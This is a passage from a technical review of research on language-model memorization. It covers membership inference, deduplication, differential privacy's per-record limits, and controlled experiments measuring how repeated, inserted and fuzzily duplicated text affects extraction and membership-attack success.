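Membership inference can also identify training documents that the model is unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack flagged most strongly in the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training documents. Yet the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Deduplication can therefore sharply reduce copying and still leave membership inference about as effective as before.

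Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AttenMIA* with another attack, which examines how strongly a model links each token to the others. Deduplication changed the attack's AUC on Pythia models by at most 0.03.

### Differential privacy and repeated records

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence the outcome of training. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible set of outcomes,

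Pr(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without the record)

where ε is a number that the developer chooses, and smaller values give more protection. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11 percent. One such outcome is a model that regurgitates the record.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If the training data contain k copies, removing them all takes k steps, and the limit becomes e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, ten copies raise the limit from a factor of 1.1 to 2.7, and 100 copies raise it to about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. These are worst-case limits, not predictions, but they are why Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers need deduplication even when they train with differential privacy.

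Maricato recommends differential privacy because it is the only defense he considers that comes with a guarantee. A guarantee for each document would be weaker for an address that appears in many different documents. A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single record, but would first have to find all of that person's information. Carlini, Lee and colleagues note that differentially private training is also slow and expensive and tends to produce worse models.

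### Deduplicated corpora and repeated epochs

Deduplication has become standard for large open collections of web text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) lists FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM, Dolma and RedPajama-v2 as aggressively deduplicated and filtered, although near-duplicates and reworded templates remain.

Developers also have reasons other than privacy to deduplicate training data. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated C4 predicted new text at least as well as a model trained on the original C4, even though the deduplicated dataset was smaller. They also mention possible drawbacks that they did not test. Deduplication may hurt performance on tasks that depend on memorized facts, and it may remove a repeated credit to an author while leaving the author's words in the dataset.

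Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how much duplicates harm a model's performance. They devoted 10 percent of each model's training to a small pool of repeated documents and varied the size of the pool. The smaller the pool, the more often each document was repeated. A moderate number of repeats did the most harm. In the worst case, a 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained without repeats on two-thirds of the computing power. The rise in prediction error was small, between 1 and 4 percent, but the wasted computing power was considerable.

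According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, developers have run short of high-quality public text and so have to train on the same data for several epochs, which reintroduces repetition. They cite earlier research in which training for up to about four epochs on a whole dataset barely reduced performance. That research measured how well a model predicts new text, not how much it reveals about its training data. After four epochs on a perfectly deduplicated dataset, a model has still trained four times on every passage, including a home address that occurs only once.

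## Inserting text a chosen number of times

Repeated text is often easier text, so a model may do better on it for reasons other than repetition. In controlled insertion, researchers therefore add chosen texts to the training data and decide at random how many copies of each to add. The texts that get one copy and those that get 16 should then contain about the same mix of easy and hard text, so any difference in memorization too large to be chance must come from the extra copies. Some texts get no copies, and the model's results on those show how well it can do by guessing.

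### Copies, corpus size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They inserted book passages, made-up biographies, chat logs and test questions between 0 and 256 times each. Before inserting them, they removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text, so that each text appeared only as many times as they had chosen. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

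They then tried several membership attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The simplest, the loss attack, ranks texts by how well the model predicts them and needs no reference model. Its AUC depended heavily on the number of copies:

| Copies | Obscure book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
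| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack did little better than guessing when a text was inserted once, and was almost perfect when it was inserted 64 times. The type of text matters too, since 16 copies of a biography were easier to detect than 16 copies of a book passage.

A model needs to see more copies of a text to reproduce it than to get measurably better at predicting it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved predictions of it, but exact completions became more common only at 16. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt included most of the others, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

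The number of copies isn't enough to predict memorization. On nearly every test, the same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, though they compared only two sizes. This may help explain why, in the 2022 paper, extra epochs increased copying less than extra duplicates did, since extra epochs leave a passage's share of the data unchanged. A larger corpus also puts more unrelated text between one copy and the next, so the model has more time to forget the passage.

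Six further 1-billion-parameter models showed that a model can forget inserted text almost completely. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized text after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models did.

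### The gain from each exposure

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of each exposure more precisely. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and its order. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training, replacing 0.135 percent of them with documents of their own. The institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, served as the control.

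The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair matched in source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one to insert. For each document the researchers calculated the gain:

gain = average log-likelihood per token in the new model − average log-likelihood per token in the twin

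The effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its held-out partner, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For new documents, one exposure had an average effect of 0.0221 nats, which makes each token about 2.2 percent more probable.

The new model predicted research papers it had never trained on better than its twin did, by 0.0421 nats per token, probably because it had trained on so many other papers. Training once on a paper added another 0.0232. Comparing the two models without the partners would therefore have nearly tripled the apparent effect of one exposure.

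Some research papers went in more than once:

| Exposures | Effect per token (nats) | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect reached 0.3281 nats at 16 exposures and 0.7258 at 32. A power law fitted to all six values has an exponent of 1.00, so the effect on log-likelihood is proportional to the number of exposures. The detection rates are less certain because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one exposure, so one or two held-out papers set the cutoff. The test also used the twin as its reference model, which no real attacker would have. Across all documents inserted once, the loss attack without a reference model had an AUC of only 0.519.

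Another result from Banaei and colleagues complicates the Hubble finding on timing. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run lost at least 79 percent of their peak gain by the end, but still finished with about as large a gain as documents inserted late. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, fell steadily to zero during the run, so later documents had a smaller initial effect. Placing sensitive text early may therefore help less under some training schedules than under others.

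### A possible explanation for superlinear copying

A proportional gain in log-likelihood could produce much faster growth in copying, because equal gains per token multiply across a passage. If each exposure adds c nats per token, then for a passage of n tokens

Pr(passage after r exposures) = Pr(passage after none) × e^(ncr)

A passage's probability grows exponentially with the number of exposures. At the rate in the OLMo 2 study, ten exposures would add about 0.2 nats per token to the passage's log-probability, compared with 0.023 for one. The difference of 0.177 would make a 25-token passage e^(25 × 0.177), or about 80, times as probable, and a 50-token passage about 7,000 times as probable. Kandpal and colleagues reported a thousandfold difference between ten occurrences and one, which is between these two figures.

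This calculation is only an illustration and appears in neither paper. It applies gains measured on whole research papers, late in the training of one model, to short web passages that other models copied. It assumes that every passage gains the average amount. It also gives only the ratio between two probabilities, which may both be tiny. A 50-token passage with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and multiplying that by 7,000 still leaves almost no chance that a model will write it.

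The 2022 results also count against the explanation. If gains multiplied across a passage, doubling its length would square the factor, turning a thousandfold difference into a millionfold one. Longer sequences would then have much steeper curves, but the curves had nearly the same shape at every length.

The results for extra epochs are a second problem. Doubling the epochs gives a passage that occurs once two exposures instead of one, and a passage that occurs ten times 20 instead of ten. If each exposure raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats, a 25-token passage that occurs once becomes about 1.6 times as probable, and one that occurs ten times becomes about 150 times as probable. But Kandpal and colleagues found an increase of about three times at every duplicate count.

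Once a model starts reproducing a memorized passage, it may continue with little uncertainty, so extra length would hardly matter. Repetition would then mainly affect whether the model starts the passage. This would fit the similar curves, but nobody has tested it, and the superlinear trend still has no established explanation.

### Extraction at six levels of repetition

Neither insertion study measured how often a model writes a passage unprompted, so neither can directly confirm the 2022 curve. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* comes closer because it measures extraction, though with prompts. The researchers fine-tuned four small models (trained them further on a narrower dataset) for three epochs, using data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before an address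 or number and checked whether its greedy output contained the missing details.

| Copies | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

In every model, extraction at first rose faster than the number of copies. Gemma-2-2B reproduced about 110 times as many details at ten copies as at one, though the one-copy rate is based on only about five successes in 600 attempts. The rates then levelled off as they approached 100 percent. Models varied widely in how many copies the initial rise required, so no single count is safe for every model.

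Each level used different addresses and numbers, so some levels may have been easier to memorize than others. The researchers therefore also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 items at increasing numbers of copies. It reproduced none of them after one copy, 36 percent after five, 90 percent after ten and 98 percent after 50. Because the wording stayed the same, the steep rise must come from repetition. The rise does not establish the exponent of the 2022 curve, however, because in a yes-or-no test a steady improvement in the model's predictions can turn many failures into successes at about the same number of copies.

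Fine-tuning with differential privacy, at an ε of 5, prevented extraction in all 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. Against the attacks in the study, this protection was much stronger than the formal guarantee, which for 50 copies allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of e²⁵⁰. It also lowered Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 79 to 47 percent. VaultGemma's developers had used differential privacy in its original training, but this did not protect details that appeared only during ordinary fine-tuning.

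### How much a fuzzy duplicate counts

These experiments all repeat identical text, but much of the repetition on the web is inexact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a fuzzy duplicate contributes to memorization compared with an exact one. They had a language model write 200 sequences of 100 tokens each and flipped a coin to decide whether to insert each one. They put each selected sequence into a book once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained GPT-Neo 1.3B further on the books and calculated how well a membership attack could identify the original sequences.

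For comparison, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies and found the number that gave the same AUC. The value of one fuzzy duplicate is

ρ = (equivalent number of exact copies − 1) ÷ (10 − 1)

where the 1s remove the original, which is present in both cases. In one run with ten tokens changed, the original and its nine variants had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each variant therefore counted for 5.36/9, or about 0.6 of an exact copy. The averages over five runs were:

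| Change to the 100-token sequence | Value of one variant (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens replaced with plausible ones | about 0.8 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Three other models gave similar results when tokens were replaced. Fuzzy duplicates also helped GPT-Neo complete the original sequences more accurately, so their effect is not limited to membership attacks.

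Shilov and colleagues then searched for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times, scanned 5 percent of the corpus and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 more variants within 14 edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. If each variant counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, the variants add the equivalent of at least 2,400 copies to the original 1,000. This estimate assumes that the 0.6 figure, measured with ten copies, also holds for thousands. The sequences were also far from typical, because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated ones.

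Removing repeated strings of 50 tokens, as was done for the deduplicated C4 model in the 2022 paper, would catch many of these variants but not all, because a few scattered changes can leave no run of 50 matching tokens. Shilov and colleagues estimate that about 2,500 variants within 20 edits of each sequence would survive. This supports the suspicion of Carlini, Lee and colleagues that deduplication did not help with the most repeated text because it was incomplete.

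Fuzzy duplicates may also have distorted the 2022 curve, which plots copying against exact duplicates only. If passages with ten exact copies tend to have far more than ten times as many fuzzy duplicates as passages with one, the curve will look too steep. Passages with one exact copy and many fuzzy duplicates would make it look flatter by raising the rate of copying at the low end. Nobody has redrawn the curve to include fuzzy duplicates.

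### Shared wording and shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization is mainly syntactic, by which they mean it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. A sequence with 15 random replacements contributed more to memorization than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements damaged its meaning and the paraphrases preserved it. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording also contributed more.

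Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in news articles in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned Pythia on near-copies of articles but not the articles themselves, then ran a loss-based membership test with an expected false-positive rate of 5 percent. The test wrongly flagged 88 percent of the absent articles as training data. When the training data instead contained paraphrases with little shared wording, it flagged 10 percent. Paraphrases had a larger effect when the fine-tuning was heavier.

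Texts with the same meaning may also act more like duplicates in larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on each of 1,000 web documents would adjust a model's parameters, and compared this with the adjustment from a translation of the same document. In weaker models, the two adjustments were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike.

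The two findings are compatible, because Kazdan and colleagues did not measure verbatim copying. A French translation can reinforce what a model has learned from an English page without making the exact English sentences much more likely. Kazdan and colleagues also could not afford to train models large enough to recognize translations as duplicates, so their training experiments used exact repeats. Shilov and colleagues studied models with at most 2.7 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones trained from scratch might depend more on meaning.

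The distinction matters less for privacy than for copyright, since a fact can leak in any wording. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on varied paraphrases of the made-up biographies instead of identical copies. At high repetition, this model was better than the original at supplying personal details when the prompt gave only a name. Deduplication by string matching would leave most such paraphrases in the training data.
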